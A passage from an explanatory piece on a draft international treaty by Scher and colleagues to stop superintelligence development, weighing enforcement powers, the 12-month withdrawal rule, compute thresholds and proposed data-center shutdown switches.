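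Critics also fear the powers that enforcement would require. Governments would track researchers, read training data and control nearly all large-scale computing. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is more dangerous to freedom, because the first people to control a superintelligence, perhaps fewer than ten, could hold power that nobody could take back. They suggest narrow legal powers and more openness as safeguards. Their answer is strongest if superintelligence is close. It does not help countries without a seat on the Executive Council, because they would have to accept decisions that only Washington and Beijing could veto.

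Others might find the draft too lenient, because it leaves the chips in place. A member must give 12 months' notice before withdrawing, and in that time 100,000 H100s could complete more than 10²⁷ FLOP. The draft therefore requires a departing country to hand over or disable its large clusters, but a government that had decided to race would have a strong reason to refuse.

Scher and colleagues mention stronger protections that they left out. The United States and China could install switches in each other's data centers that would permanently shut the centers down, or move important clusters to third countries that could confiscate them. Either measure would make withdrawal much less attractive, but it would also mean trusting a rival or a neutral host not to cut off computing that a large part of the economy had come to depend on.
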